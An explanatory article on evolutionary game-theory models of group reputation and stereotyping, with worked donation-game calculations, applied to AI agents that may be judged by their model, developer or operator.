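# Judging AI agents by model family or developer: group reputation, stereotyping and cooperation

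## What does it mean to judge an AI agent by its category?

Group reputation is a good or bad standing that observers give to a whole category after watching some of its members, and then apply to every member. An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out tasks for a user. Its category may be the model it runs on, the company that trained the model, or the company that deployed the agent. Much of the theory comes from evolutionary biology and was developed with people in mind. Researchers in that field use mathematical models to work out when reputation makes it worthwhile to help strangers.

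The same situation can arise between AI agents. Suppose an agent working for a small importer asks a shipping company's agent to look up a customs code. The look-up would take the shipping company a little computing time and save the importer much more. The shipping agent has no record of the importer's agent and knows only which model it runs on, because the message header includes the model's name. Last week, a different agent running on that model refused a similar request from a third company. If the shipping agent now refuses because of that, it is judging the importer's agent by its category. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, point out that systems increasingly mix models from several providers, and that an agent's identity can reach its peers through system prompts, agent names or message headers.

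### The donation game

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation that lasts because third parties help those who have a reputation for helping others. Theorists study it with the donation game, in which two players meet once. The donor either gives up an amount c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or does nothing, in which case neither player gains or loses. Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024), in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, use b = 3 and c = 1 for most of their results, so a donor who helps loses 1 and the recipient gains 3. If everyone takes one turn in each role, each player gains 2 when everyone helps and nothing when nobody does.

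A donor that considers only the current encounter has no reason to help. In *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, Masuda (2012) analysed a version with an infinitely large population, where no two players ever meet twice. The recipient therefore can't repay the favour, and any reward has to come from somebody else. Reputation makes this possible because observers label the donor good or bad based on what it does, and later donors can act on that label.

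An unconditional cooperator helps everyone, and an unconditional defector helps no one ("defecting" means refusing to help). A discriminator helps recipients with a good reputation and refuses those with a bad one. Indirect reciprocity depends on discriminators because they are the only players who reward a good reputation.

### Four norms for judging a donor

Observers need a rule, which theorists call a social norm, for turning what they see into a label. The table below shows the four most common norms in this literature, and each cell gives the donor's new reputation.

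| Norm | Donor helps a good recipient | Donor refuses a good recipient | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

The four norms treat good recipients the same way but differ over bad ones. Scoring, also known as image scoring, ignores the recipient's reputation, so Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) call it a first-order norm in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*. The other three are second-order norms because they take the recipient's reputation into account. (Third-order norms also consider the donor's own previous reputation.) Scoring's weakness is that a discriminator who refuses to help a known defector gets a bad reputation. Simple Standing and Stern Judging both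 excuse that refusal, but Stern Judging also gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps the defector. Under Shunning, donors who meet a bad recipient get a bad reputation whether or not they help, so bad reputations spread.

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) reports how much cooperation each norm produces in a model population of 100 players, where the benefit of cooperation is five times its cost. When all players shared the same view of each other, the average level of cooperation, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.96 under Stern Judging, 0.75 under Simple Standing, 0.51 under Scoring and 0.24 under Shunning. This order depends on the shared view. When players kept private opinions, a norm close to Stern Judging produced almost no cooperation, while norms close to Scoring held up moderately well. Stern Judging is fragile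 here because one disagreement leads to another. If a player refuses to help a recipient it considers bad, an observer who considers that recipient good will then think badly of the refuser.

Pires and colleagues also tested which norm language models apply. They gave 21 models a set of 43,200 short scenarios in which one person, the donor, helps or refuses another, and asked them to judge the donor. Every model except Llama 2 7B broadly judged it good to help a good recipient and bad to refuse one. Most called it good to help a bad recipient but varied on refusing one, which puts them between Scoring and Simple Standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging. These models are now old. In newer tests on games with several players at once, Wei and colleagues found that language models moved towards punitive refusal when they received richer information about the other players. The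 norm therefore seems to depend on the model and the information in its prompt, so theorists who want to apply these results to AI agents cannot assume a particular norm.

Mistakes complicate all four norms. An execution error occurs when a donor means to help and fails to. An assessment error occurs when an observer gives the wrong label. Kawakatsu and colleagues set both at 2 percent. Under Stern Judging, a discriminator who means to help a good recipient then comes out good with probability 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.9608. (The small second term covers the lucky case in which the donor fails and the observer approves by mistake.) A discriminator who refuses a bad recipient comes out good with probability 0.98. Let g stand for the share of players in good standing. In a population of discriminators who all hold the same view of each player, g settles where

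g = 0.9608g + 0.98(1 − g),

which makes g about 0.96.

Their payoff equations show how much a good reputation is worth. If looking up reputations doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, each discriminator in this population earns about 1.88 a round, a little under the 2 that faultless cooperation would bring. A lone unconditional defector among them is in good standing only 6 percent of the time and earns 0.17. A lone unconditional cooperator earns 1.74, slightly less than the discriminators, because it keeps helping bad recipients and observers who follow Stern Judging lower its reputation for doing so.

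### From one record to a shared one

Everything so far assumes individual reputation, which rests on a player's own acts. Under group reputation, all members of a category share one standing. In the model of Kawakatsu and colleagues, an observer picks a random member of the group, judges one of that member's acts by the prevailing norm, and applies the verdict to the whole group. They call the result a stereotype, which can be favourable or unfavourable. A discriminator consults the recipient's group reputation with probability p and the individual reputation otherwise. Using the individual reputation can carry an access cost, because keeping track of each stranger takes effort. Masuda had earlier used a narrower version, in which players know the personal reputations of their own group's members but assign a single value to each of the other groups. Social psychologists call this tendency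 out-group homogeneity.

Applying both systems to the same act shows how they differ. Suppose the agent that refused last week is one of 25 running on the same model. The agent it turned away had a good reputation, and the other 24 agents on the model, including the importer's, have behaved well.

Under individual reputation, an observer who sees the refusal marks the refuser as bad. Every discriminator that meets the refuser then withholds help, and the refuser loses 3 each time, until an observer sees it do better. The other 24 records don't change, and the importer's agent gets its customs code.

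Under group reputation, the outcome depends on which agent the observer happens to watch, and there is a 1 in 25 chance that it is the refuser. If the observer watches one of the others, the category keeps its good reputation and the refuser continues to receive help. If the observer watches the refuser, all 25 agents get a bad reputation, and each loses 3 whenever it meets a discriminator. In that case, the importer's agent does not get its code. Leaving knock-on effects aside, the category's total expected loss is the same as the loss the refuser alone would have suffered under individual reputation, because a 1 in 25 chance of that loss now applies to 25 agents. The refuser's own expected loss is one twenty-fifth of what it would have been.

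A group's reputation also affects how observers judge anyone who deals with its members. In this model, an observer judging the donor's group treats the recipient as good or bad according to the recipient's group. Under Stern Judging, a shipping agent that helps the blameless importer's agent after the category has turned bad therefore risks damaging its own group's reputation, while one that refuses reflects well on its group.

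A group's reputation can help its members as well as hurt them. In Penn Today's *Does stereotyping impact cooperative behavior?*, Joshua Plotkin, the senior author of the 2024 model, gave the example of a loan applicant known for weightlifting, at a bank that has a view of weightlifters. The applicant benefits if the bank thinks weightlifters are disciplined and suffers, even with sound finances, if it thinks badly of them. Whether such judgments make a whole population cooperate more or less depends on how widely each kind of reputation circulates.

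Group reputation is easily confused with two older ideas. In tag-based cooperation, players help others who carry a particular label, often their own, whatever those others have done. In statistical discrimination, a concept from economics, people use a fixed group label as a proxy for individual qualities that are hard to find out. Kawakatsu and colleagues distinguish group reputation from these because it depends on observed behaviour. It changes with what members do, so it can go from good to bad and back. The shipping agent that refuses because of last week's incident is acting on group reputation. If it would have refused any agent running on a model other than its own, even without the incident, it is following a tag.

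### The categories an AI agent belongs to

In the mathematical models, each player belongs to exactly one group, but the importer's agent belongs to several, and what members have in common differs from group to group.

The lowest level is the instance, one running copy of a model with its own context and task. It is the closest match to the individual in the theory. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, tie an instance to a context window (the text the model can see) and an initial user, so one chat session is roughly one instance. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, add the instance's memory and available tools, and note that instances of the same model can behave differently and so may deserve different treatment. Their behaviour can differ because users give different instructions, an attacker hijacks one session, or something malfunctions.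 An instance can also be short-lived, leaving little time to build up a record. Experimenters can design around this problem. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a repeated donation game, gives each player a name and a public log where it can look up its current donor's past behaviour.

Instances of one model version share the same trained weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to a given input, but not instructions, tools or conversation history. Models in a family share a brand name, such as Claude or Llama, but each version has its own weights, and the name can be a poor guide to how a model behaves. Pires and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet applied very different norms to the same scenarios. The Llama models differed even more. Llama 2 13B mixed Simple Standing with Scoring, Llama 3.1 8B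 mixed Shunning with Scoring, and Llama 3.3 70B leaned towards Stern Judging. These findings concern how models judge others, and models may act differently when it is their turn to help, but the findings are still evidence against assuming that all models in a family behave alike.

The developer, the organisation that trains the model, may have more than one model family, as Google does with Gemini and Gemma. These models share a maker, with its training methods and policies. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an instance and chooses its instructions and tools. One operator may run agents on models from several developers, in which case the agents share instructions but not weights. Agents with the same operator can therefore belong to different model families and developers, and the importer's agent could be in good standing as one company's agent and in bad standing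 as a copy of its model. Which of these levels a record should attach to is a separate question from which of them a stranger can see.

An AI agent can currently learn only some facts about an agent it hasn't dealt with before. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed a unique identifier for each agent that would link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. The systems now in use or in draft reveal less. Under the A2A protocol, a standard for communication between agents, an agent publishes a card describing itself. The fields that Google Cloud documents for this card include the agent's name, provider, version and skills, but none is dedicated to the underlying model. A shipping agent that relied only on the card might recognise the company behind a request without learning which model the requesting agent runs on.

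Websites face a similar limit. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a draft protocol in which automated visitors sign their requests so that a site can verify who sent them. An earlier draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), published through the internet standards body IETF, proposes that the bot's provider own the signing key. According to that draft, agents already identify themselves partly so that sites can monitor and limit traffic from each operator. The operator is the company that provides the service, not necessarily the person instructing the agent. For example, Cloudflare's directory entry *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the operator and classes the agent as one that end users can control.

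According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, every request from that browser names ChatGPT as the signing agent so that sites can admit genuine traffic. The name is the same whoever set the task, so a site that blocked it after one user's misconduct would also block everyone else's requests.

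## When does group reputation split a population into camps?

A website that blocks every request signed by ChatGPT keeps one record for a whole category of outsiders. The company behind the site can probably tell which of its own agents have misbehaved. Masuda built his 2012 model around this difference in knowledge to find out when it leaves players helping everyone and when it produces in-group favouritism, in which they help members of their own category more than others.

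### Personal records for insiders, one value for outsiders

The model has infinitely many groups, each infinitely large. In each round, a donor meets a recipient, who comes from the donor's own group with probability r and from another group otherwise. The donor judges a recipient from its own group by that recipient's personal record, and a recipient from another group by the single value for that group.

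Observers use three rules, which Masuda calls sub-norms, and the rules may differ from one another.

| Rule | Who judges | Whom the donor met | What the verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home rule | A member of the donor's group | A fellow member | The donor's personal record |
| Border rule | A member of the donor's group | An outsider | The donor's personal record |
| Outside rule | Someone from another group | An outsider | The value of the donor's whole group |

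Outsiders don't judge what happens between two members of the same group, because they can't see the personal record on which the donor acted. (Masuda also tried a version in which they do judge it, with roughly the same results.)

Each rule, like the four common norms, gives a verdict of good or bad in each of four cases, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. A social norm consists of three rules chosen separately, which gives 16³ = 4,096 norms. Donors can always help, always refuse, help only the good or help only the bad, and they can choose differently for insiders and outsiders, which gives 4² = 16 strategies. Masuda checked all 65,536 combinations of norm and strategy.

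He tested each combination in two ways. In the first test, a single mutant with a different strategy appears in a group. The mutant is too small a part of the group to change the group's value, so only its personal record suffers. In the second, a whole group of mutants appears, and their conduct changes their group's value. The second test is needed because some populations pass only the first. For example, if outsiders approved of everything, a group whose members helped one another and refused everyone else would earn more than its fully cooperative neighbours.

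Cooperation passes the single-mutant test when br > c. A lone defector in a fully cooperative population saves c each time it would otherwise have helped. Outsiders still help it because they judge it only by its group's reputation, so it loses b only in the share r of encounters that are within its own group. With b = 3 and c = 1, more than a third of encounters must be between insiders. Masuda suggests that fast competition between groups could remove this condition, since a group full of defectors earns less and might die out before defection spreads to others, but he did not model that process.

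### How a group's value settles

Let p_g be the long-run chance that a group has a good value. Let F_G be the chance that outsiders call the donor's group good after the donor has met someone from a good outside group, and F_B the same chance after the donor has met someone from a bad one. In a share r of rounds the donor meets a fellow member and the group's value stays as it was. In the other rounds outsiders give the group a new value. At equilibrium, therefore,

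p_g = r p_g + (1 − r)[p_g F_G + (1 − p_g) F_B].

Subtracting r p_g from both sides and dividing by 1 − r removes r altogether:

p_g = p_g F_G + (1 − p_g) F_B, and so p_g = F_B / (1 − F_G + F_B).

How often groups meet affects how quickly their values change, but not where those values settle.

Now suppose that donors discriminate by group value and that observers give the wrong verdict with probability e. A donor who meets someone from a good group helps, and observers approve under all four common norms, so F_G = 1 − e. A donor who meets someone from a bad group refuses. Observers who follow Scoring call that refusal bad, so F_B = e and

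p_g = e / (e + e) = 1/2.

Observers who follow Stern Judging call it good, so F_B = 1 − e and

p_g = (1 − e) / (e + 1 − e) = 1 − e.

The result for Scoring is 1/2 however rare mistakes are. Under Scoring, the donor's group in effect takes on the value of the group it has just dealt with, because helping a good group looks good and refusing a bad one looks bad. Only mistakes change a value, and they do so equally often in both directions, so in the long run half the groups are bad. Under Stern Judging, helping a good group and refusing a bad one both look good, so a bad value lasts only until the next correct judgment. Simple Standing gives the same result here as Stern Judging, and Shunning the same as Scoring, because the rules in each pair differ only in how they judge helping a bad recipient, which discriminators never do.

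### Which norms produce camps

Of the combinations that pass both tests, Masuda concentrated on the 270 in which insiders always help one another. They lead to three outcomes.

In 18 of them, everyone helps everyone. The outside rule is Simple Standing or Stern Judging, which keeps group values high, and the border rule is one of those two or Shunning. In another 12, donors always help insiders but help outsiders only half the time. The outside rule is Scoring or Shunning, so half the groups have a bad value and discriminating donors refuse to help their members. In the remaining 240, donors refuse all outsiders, and the border rule lets them do so and keep a good personal record. If b = 3, c = 1 and 60 percent of encounters are between insiders, the average payoffs for these outcomes are 2, 1.6 and 1.2, so favouritism leaves everyone worse off than full cooperation would.

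Donors who refuse every outsider ignore group values, so many different outside rules lead to the same behaviour. Each of these rules counts as a separate norm, so the count of 240 isn't evidence that complete favouritism is the most likely outcome. Masuda's analysis is also static, and he says it can't show how likely each outcome is to emerge.

If observers must use one norm for all three purposes, favouritism disappears. Insiders reliably help one another only if they judge behaviour within the group by Simple Standing, Stern Judging or Shunning. When they apply the same rule to how members treat outsiders, a member who refuses someone from a good outside group is judged bad and loses help from insiders, which rules out complete favouritism. When outsiders also apply the rule, Simple Standing and Stern Judging keep nearly all groups in good standing, so discriminators have no reason to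 refuse outsiders. Shunning does not lead to full cooperation, and an appendix lists a population using it for all three purposes that helps only half the time but treats insiders and outsiders alike.

Favouritism can persist when only two of the rules match. If the home and border rules match, donors may help outsiders only half the time, because outsiders may be using Scoring or Shunning. If the border and outside rules match, complete favouritism can survive under a rule that approves of refusing outsiders. Under any one norm, at most one strategy that produces cooperation is stable. Masuda concludes that advising players to treat outsiders better won't work unless the norm changes too.

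There is some evidence that people apply a double standard. Masuda cites a 2006 experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people punished a member of their own group more for mistreating an insider than for mistreating an outsider. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026) found a milder effect in an experiment that divided 604 Japanese participants into two groups by their taste in paintings and asked them to rate donors from 0 to 100. When a donor had helped, the recipient's reputation changed the donor's rating by about 6 points more if both were insiders than if both were outsiders. When a donor had refused, there was no clear difference between the two kinds of pair. Donors who refused a good recipient were rated about 16 points lower than donors who refused a bad one. That looks more like a single norm than a double one, but the test for refusals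 compared pairs of insiders with pairs of outsiders, whereas the border rule concerns an insider who refuses an outsider.

### Camps without a double standard

A second model from the same year, in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012), produced favouritism without a double standard. Each group has one observer, who keeps an individual record for every player in the population, but no group values, and shares these records with the group's members. Kawakatsu and colleagues call this group-wise monitoring. All observers follow the same norm, and donors act on the recipient's record regardless of the recipient's group. But the observers make mistakes independently, so two groups can hold different opinions of the same player.

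Under Stern Judging, insiders are in good standing with probability 1 − e and outsiders with probability 1/2. Donors therefore help almost every insider and about half of the outsiders, even though no donor intends to favour either group. Simple Standing produces only a slight bias. If e is 0.01 and 60 percent of encounters are between insiders, about 99 percent of insiders and 97 percent of outsiders are in good standing. Scoring produces no bias, but only half the population is in good standing and unconditional cooperators can displace the discriminators.

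Stern Judging does so badly because one disagreement leads to another, as also happens when players keep private opinions. A donor can lose standing by helping as well as by refusing, because any group that considers the recipient bad will disapprove of the help. Without mistakes, a donor looks good to another group only when that group and the donor's own group agree about the recipient. Each disagreement about a recipient thus becomes a disagreement about a donor, who will later be a recipient. New mistakes add more disagreements until the two groups agree no more often than they would by chance. Simple Standing stops half of this process, because observers who follow it never mark a donor down for helping.

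The two models differ in whether all groups see the same reputations. In Masuda's earlier model, each group's reputation is public, so a donor and an outside observer always agree about the recipient's group. Stern Judging then works well, and favouritism arises only with an outside rule such as Scoring or a border rule that tolerates refusing outsiders. In the later model, each group keeps its own records, and Stern Judging divides the population even without a double standard. Judging by category does not cause this split, because every player in that model has an individual record.

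Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, confirmed the pattern in a population of "gossip groups", whose members share opinions only within their own group. The table compares their figures for two equal groups with the values from Masuda's formula. Both use an assessment error of 2 percent, and Kessinger and colleagues also include an execution error of 2 percent.

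| Norm used by everyone | Public group values: groups in good standing | Separate records: insiders in good standing | Separate records: outsiders in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Simple Standing | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Stern Judging | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Shunning | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Under Stern Judging, dividing one gossip group into two lowered the cooperation rate among discriminators from 0.93 to 0.71. The rate fell further with three or more groups, and with enough groups defectors could take over. Under Simple Standing, cooperation fell little regardless of the number of groups. Cooperation also fell less when players interacted mostly within their own group, since disagreements between groups then mattered less often.

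Kessinger and colleagues also let players move to whichever group earned more. When both groups followed the same norm, the larger one grew until it absorbed the smaller, because its members shared their opinions with more of the people they met. When the norms differed, a group that followed Stern Judging could usually take over even if it started as the minority. Its members thought well of one another and poorly of the other group, so they seldom helped the other group without getting help in return. Stern Judging, the norm that divides a population most, is therefore also the most likely to spread, at least while players can change groups.

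### Learning agents with group identities

These models assume that successful strategies spread. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, asked whether artificial agents would find the cooperative outcomes by trial and error. They used 50 simple reinforcement learners, 45 in a majority group and 5 in a minority. A recipient could have a good or bad reputation and be an insider or an outsider. For each of these four combinations, each learner kept running scores for helping and refusing, and usually chose the action with the higher score. Reputations were individual and public. The rules for assigning them could differ for dealings within a group and across groups, which allowed 256 possible norms.

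Before running the learners, Smit and Santos worked out which outcomes were stable. The norms that gave the most cooperation and the most equal payoffs used Simple Standing or Stern Judging both within and across groups, which agrees with Masuda. Stern Judging did not split this population, which is expected when everyone sees the same records. Using Scoring across groups did little harm as long as one of the two better norms applied within groups. In Masuda's model, the same choice halves the help that outsiders receive. The results probably differ because in Smit and Santos's model an agent's good conduct within its group also counts toward its reputation with outsiders.

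Group size also mattered. When the majority refused everyone, the minority could not sustain cooperation even among its own members, but a minority that refused everyone did not have this effect on the majority. Masuda's condition may explain this. Minority members met their own group in only a tenth of their encounters, while majority members did so in nine-tenths. Because the benefit was five times the cost, br was half of c for the minority and 4.5 times c for the majority.

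The learners did worse than the stability analysis predicted. Smit and Santos ran each simulation 50 times, with 250,000 encounters per run. Even when the benefit of cooperation was ten times its cost, the learners did not reliably reach the cooperative outcome under several norms that the analysis had found stable. Under Stern Judging, they fell only slightly short. When the benefit was smaller, success under Stern Judging depended on how many agents started out as discriminators who ignored group identity. This is early evidence that artificial agents can learn to cooperate across group lines under a suitable norm, but the learners were very simple and the experimenters imposed the norm. Determining whether language-model agents form factions requires separate experiments.

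### Which AI agents form a group?

In all of these models, group members know one another's records, but instances of one AI model don't have access to each other's records unless some system shares them. Masuda notes that his condition br > c has the same form as an older one, bq > c, in which q is the chance of knowing the recipient's reputation. If instances of an AI model cannot look one another up, q is zero and bq > c fails, however often they interact.

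A shared log would supply the missing records. A company that operates a fleet of agents could keep one, and so could a marketplace where agents from many companies trade. Either is a more natural place for a log than a model family, though strangers may see only the name of the model. In Masuda's groups, outsiders judge members by their group, and insiders share information within it. For AI agents, the group that outsiders judge may not be the group that shares information. Fifty companies may run agents on one model and all suffer when it gets a bad reputation, yet have no common record of which agent was responsible, so nobody can apply the border rule.

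The models with separate records apply more easily to AI agents, because they don't depend on model families. Suppose two freight marketplaces each rate every agent they see and don't exchange ratings. If both use a rule close to Stern Judging, agents on one marketplace will eventually refuse about half of those on the other, whatever models they run on. The marketplaces could prevent this by pooling their ratings or by using a rule closer to Simple Standing. If they did neither, operators might move their agents to the larger marketplace, as the players in Kessinger and colleagues' model do.

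Scoring and Simple Standing lead to very different group values in Masuda's formula, and Pires and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested fell between the two. A mixture of the norms gives values much closer to those of Simple Standing. Suppose that observers excuse a refusal to help a bad group in one case in ten and otherwise follow Scoring. With an error rate of 2 percent, F_B is 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.116, and p_g is 0.116 / 0.136, or about 0.85. If they excuse it half the time, p_g is about 0.96. Occasional leniency is enough to keep most groups in good standing when their values are public, although the formula does not show whether discriminators would survive competition from other strategies under such a mixture.

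## Does judging by category raise or lower cooperation?

In Masuda's model, donors use personal records only for insiders and group values only for outsiders. Kawakatsu and colleagues let donors use either kind of record for anyone and worked out how cooperation changes as a population stereotypes more. Cooperation can rise or fall, depending on how many people share each kind of record.

### Two kinds of record and three ways to share them

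In each round of their model, everyone meets everyone else, once as donor and once as recipient. A discriminator still uses the stereotype with probability p, and it incurs the access cost, η, whenever it uses the individual record instead. Observers then update both kinds of record, each from a single act. To decide whether the donor acted well, they look up the recipient's individual record when updating an individual record, and the recipient's stereotype when updating a stereotype.

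Each kind of record can be private, group-wise or public. The table shows how many judgments each arrangement requires per round in a population of 50 with two groups.

| Sharing | Who holds the same view | Judgments for individual records | Judgments for stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Nobody, except by chance | 2,500 | 100 |
| Group-wise | Members of one group | 100 | 4 |
| Public | Everyone | 50 | 2 |

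Individual records and stereotypes can circulate to different extents, which gives nine combinations. For example, individual records would be private and the stereotype public if shipping companies kept their own notes on the agents they deal with but all read the same public report about a model.

### How often donors help

Suppose first that everyone is a discriminator who follows Stern Judging, that individual records are private and that nobody uses stereotypes. Let g be the chance that one player considers another good. A donor and an observer independently judge a recipient good or bad, which gives four cases. With both error rates at 2 percent, the donor's chance of being labeled good in each case is as follows.

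| Observer's view of the recipient | Donor's view of the recipient | Chance that the donor is labelled good |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good (donor means to help) | 0.9608 |
| Good | Bad (donor refuses) | 0.02 |
| Bad | Good (donor means to help) | 0.0392 |
| Bad | Bad (donor refuses) | 0.98 |

Weighting each case by its probability gives

g = 0.9608g² + 0.02g(1 − g) + 0.0392g(1 − g) + 0.98(1 − g)².

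The solution is g = 1/2. At that value each case has a probability of one quarter, and the four chances add up to 2. Donors therefore intend to help half the time and succeed in 98 percent of those attempts, so 49 percent of acts are cooperative.

If individual records are public instead, the donor and the observer always agree about the recipient, so the two middle cases do not occur. Then 96 percent of players are in good standing, as calculated earlier, and 94 percent of acts are cooperative. With group-wise records, about 70 percent of acts are cooperative, close to what Kessinger and colleagues found for two gossip groups.

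The same calculation works when everyone always uses stereotypes (p = 1). The equations for stereotypes then have the same form as those for individual records when nobody stereotypes (p = 0), so the result again depends only on how widely the information circulates. The next table shows the percentage of cooperative acts in both cases, calculated from the model's equations.

| Individual records | Private stereotypes | Group-wise stereotypes | Public stereotypes |
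|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 49 → 49 | 49 → 70 | 49 → 94 |
| Group-wise | 70 → 49 | 70 → 70 | 70 → 94 |
| Public | 94 → 49 | 94 → 70 | 94 → 94 |

The published curves follow the same pattern. Kawakatsu and colleagues found the most cooperation when people used either only stereotypes or only individual records. Using only stereotypes is best when stereotypes are shared more widely than individual records, and using only individual records is best when the reverse is true. If both are public or both are shared within groups, the two extremes do equally well. If both are private, stereotyping makes no difference. They conclude that how widely a record is shared matters more than whether it describes a person or a group.

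Kawakatsu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between precision and disagreement. A stereotype based on one act by one member is a poor guide to everyone else, while an individual record is more precise because it rests on the player's own conduct. But under Stern Judging, a donor keeps a good reputation only if observers share its view of the recipient. In the private case, disagreement completely cancels the advantage of precision. Unconditional defectors and unconditional cooperators are each in good standing half the time, so the record no longer distinguishes between them. A public stereotype doesn't distinguish between them either, but everyone agrees on it.

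These figures measure cooperation in a population made up entirely of discriminators. A high figure does not mean that the population could keep out defectors, who can invade when everyone relies on stereotypes.

### Mixing the two records

Partial stereotyping gives much less than its share of the benefit. When individual records are private and stereotypes are public, individual records stay half good whatever donors do, while the chance of a good stereotype is about 0.5 + 0.46p. The share of cooperative acts is then

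0.98 × [(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × (0.5 + 0.46p)] ≈ 0.49 + 0.45p².

If donors use stereotypes half the time (p = 0.5), cooperation rises only from 49 to 60 percent. The effect depends on p squared because a higher p leads more donors to act on the stereotype and also improves the stereotype, since donors and observers more often refer to the same information.

Mixing lowers cooperation even when both kinds of record are public, with a dip to about 82 percent at p = 0.5. This happens because the donor and the observer can use different records. Suppose an agent has a good individual record but its model has a bad reputation. A donor that consults the stereotype refuses to help it. An observer updating the donor's individual record sees from the agent's individual record that the donor refused a good recipient, and marks the donor down.

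The breadth of sharing matters more under some norms than others. The following percentages, again from the model's equations, apply whether the population relies only on individual records or only on stereotypes.

| Norm | Cooperative acts with private information | Cooperative acts with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 49 | 94 |
| Simple Standing | 82 | 94 |
| Scoring | 33 | 33 |
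| Shunning | 2 | 33 |

Scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so it makes no difference under that rule whether agents agree about it. Most of the language models tested by Pires and colleagues judged by roughly a mixture of Scoring and Simple Standing. Under such a mixture, a public stereotype raises cooperation by at most about 16 percentage points compared with private records. The 45-point gain under Stern Judging is therefore a poor estimate of the gain for agents built on those models.

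### How stereotyping spreads

So far p has been fixed. Kawakatsu and colleagues also study which values of p a population would reach by itself. They start with discriminators who all use the same p and add a rare player whose p is slightly different. If that player earns more, the population's p moves toward that player's value. They analyse this only for Stern Judging, mostly with b = 3 and c = 1.

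When individual records are private and stereotypes are public, a player who consults the stereotype instead of the individual record saves η. It also helps more often, because stereotypes are more often good, and the extra help lowers its payoff by about 0.45p. The help it receives doesn't change, because its private reputation averages one half either way and one player has no noticeable effect on the group's stereotype. Stereotyping therefore spreads as long as η is greater than 0.45p, and settles at p = η/0.45. When η is 0.3, p settles at about 0.66 and cooperation at 69 percent. When η is 0.45 or more, everyone always stereotypes and cooperation reaches 94 percent.

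In this arrangement, making individual records easier to access reduces cooperation. If access took no money or effort, p would fall to zero and only 49 percent of acts would be cooperative. But Kawakatsu and colleagues found that easier access improves cooperation when individual records circulate more widely than stereotypes. For an AI agent, η could be a fee for a look-up or the time and computing power needed to read a log, so whoever runs the records has some control over it. The model does not support making η as small as possible in every case.

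With public individual records, a player has more to lose by stereotyping. If nobody else stereotypes, stereotypes are good only half the time, so a player who relies on them often disagrees with observers, and its chance of being in good standing falls from 0.96 to about 0.49. It loses about 1.38 in help from others and saves about 0.45 by helping less often. Switching to stereotypes therefore benefits the player only if η is above 0.93.

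This threshold is lower when cooperation is less valuable or errors are more common. It falls to about 0.47 if b is 2 instead of 3, and to about 0.67 if both error rates are 10 percent instead of 2. Errors favour stereotyping here because using individual records carefully does less for a player's own reputation when its acts sometimes go wrong and observers sometimes mislabel them. Kawakatsu and colleagues also point out that stereotypes require fewer judgments, which gives observers fewer chances to make mistakes. However, each mistake affects a whole group. In a population of 50 with two groups, a 2 percent assessment error mislabels an average of one player per round under either system.

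When Kawakatsu and colleagues made a fifth of the population always defect, cooperation was lower, but stereotyping spread under broadly the same conditions as without these defectors.

### Why stereotyping persists

A population that already relies on stereotypes may keep using them after the reason for adopting them has gone. The harm is clearest when individual records are public and stereotypes are private. A player who consults individual records earns a better individual reputation, but only donors who also consult those records reward it, so it is rarely rewarded when almost everyone stereotypes.

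The equations give a tipping point at p = 1 − η/0.93, which is about 0.68 when η is 0.3. A population that starts below it abandons stereotypes and cooperates in 94 percent of its acts, while one that starts above it ends up always stereotyping and cooperates in 49 percent. After access costs, the average payoff is about 1.58 in the first population and 0.98 in the second, yet no single member of the second gains by changing. Lowering η to 0.1 raises the tipping point only to 0.89, so a population in which everyone always stereotypes stays as it is.

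Kawakatsu and colleagues checked their predictions by simulating populations of 50 players, with ten runs from each starting value of p. In this arrangement, p fell to zero in three of the runs that started at 0.7, although the theory predicts full stereotyping from there. The researchers attribute such exceptions to random mutations that carried p across the tipping point, which is plausible because 0.7 is close to it.

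If both kinds of record are public, the change is more abrupt. Suppose individual records start out expensive, everyone stereotypes, and η then falls gradually. Everyone keeps stereotyping until η reaches about 0.45. Then p declines slowly to about 0.85 as η falls to 0.35, and drops straight to zero if η falls any further. Raising η back to 0.4 would not restore stereotyping, because a population that uses only individual records is stable until η passes 0.93. Between 0.35 and 0.93, the population's behavior therefore depends on its history.

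The jump raises cooperation from about 86 to 94 percent, but players then incur an access cost for every look-up. With η at 0.35, the average payoff after access costs is about 1.68 just before the jump and 1.53 after it. Persistent stereotyping therefore reduces cooperation in this case without lowering the average payoff. The arrangement with private stereotypes better supports Kawakatsu and colleagues' claim that a population can be stuck with stereotypes when it would earn more without them.

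All of these results assume that everyone follows the same norm and keeps following it. Murase and Hilbe (2024) studied transitions between thousands of norms. They found that cooperation in well-mixed populations is fragile when any norm of a given complexity can appear, although cooperative norms can persist when the population has some group structure. The 94 percent figure is therefore best read as what Stern Judging can achieve once everyone has adopted it.

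### Judging a group by more than one act

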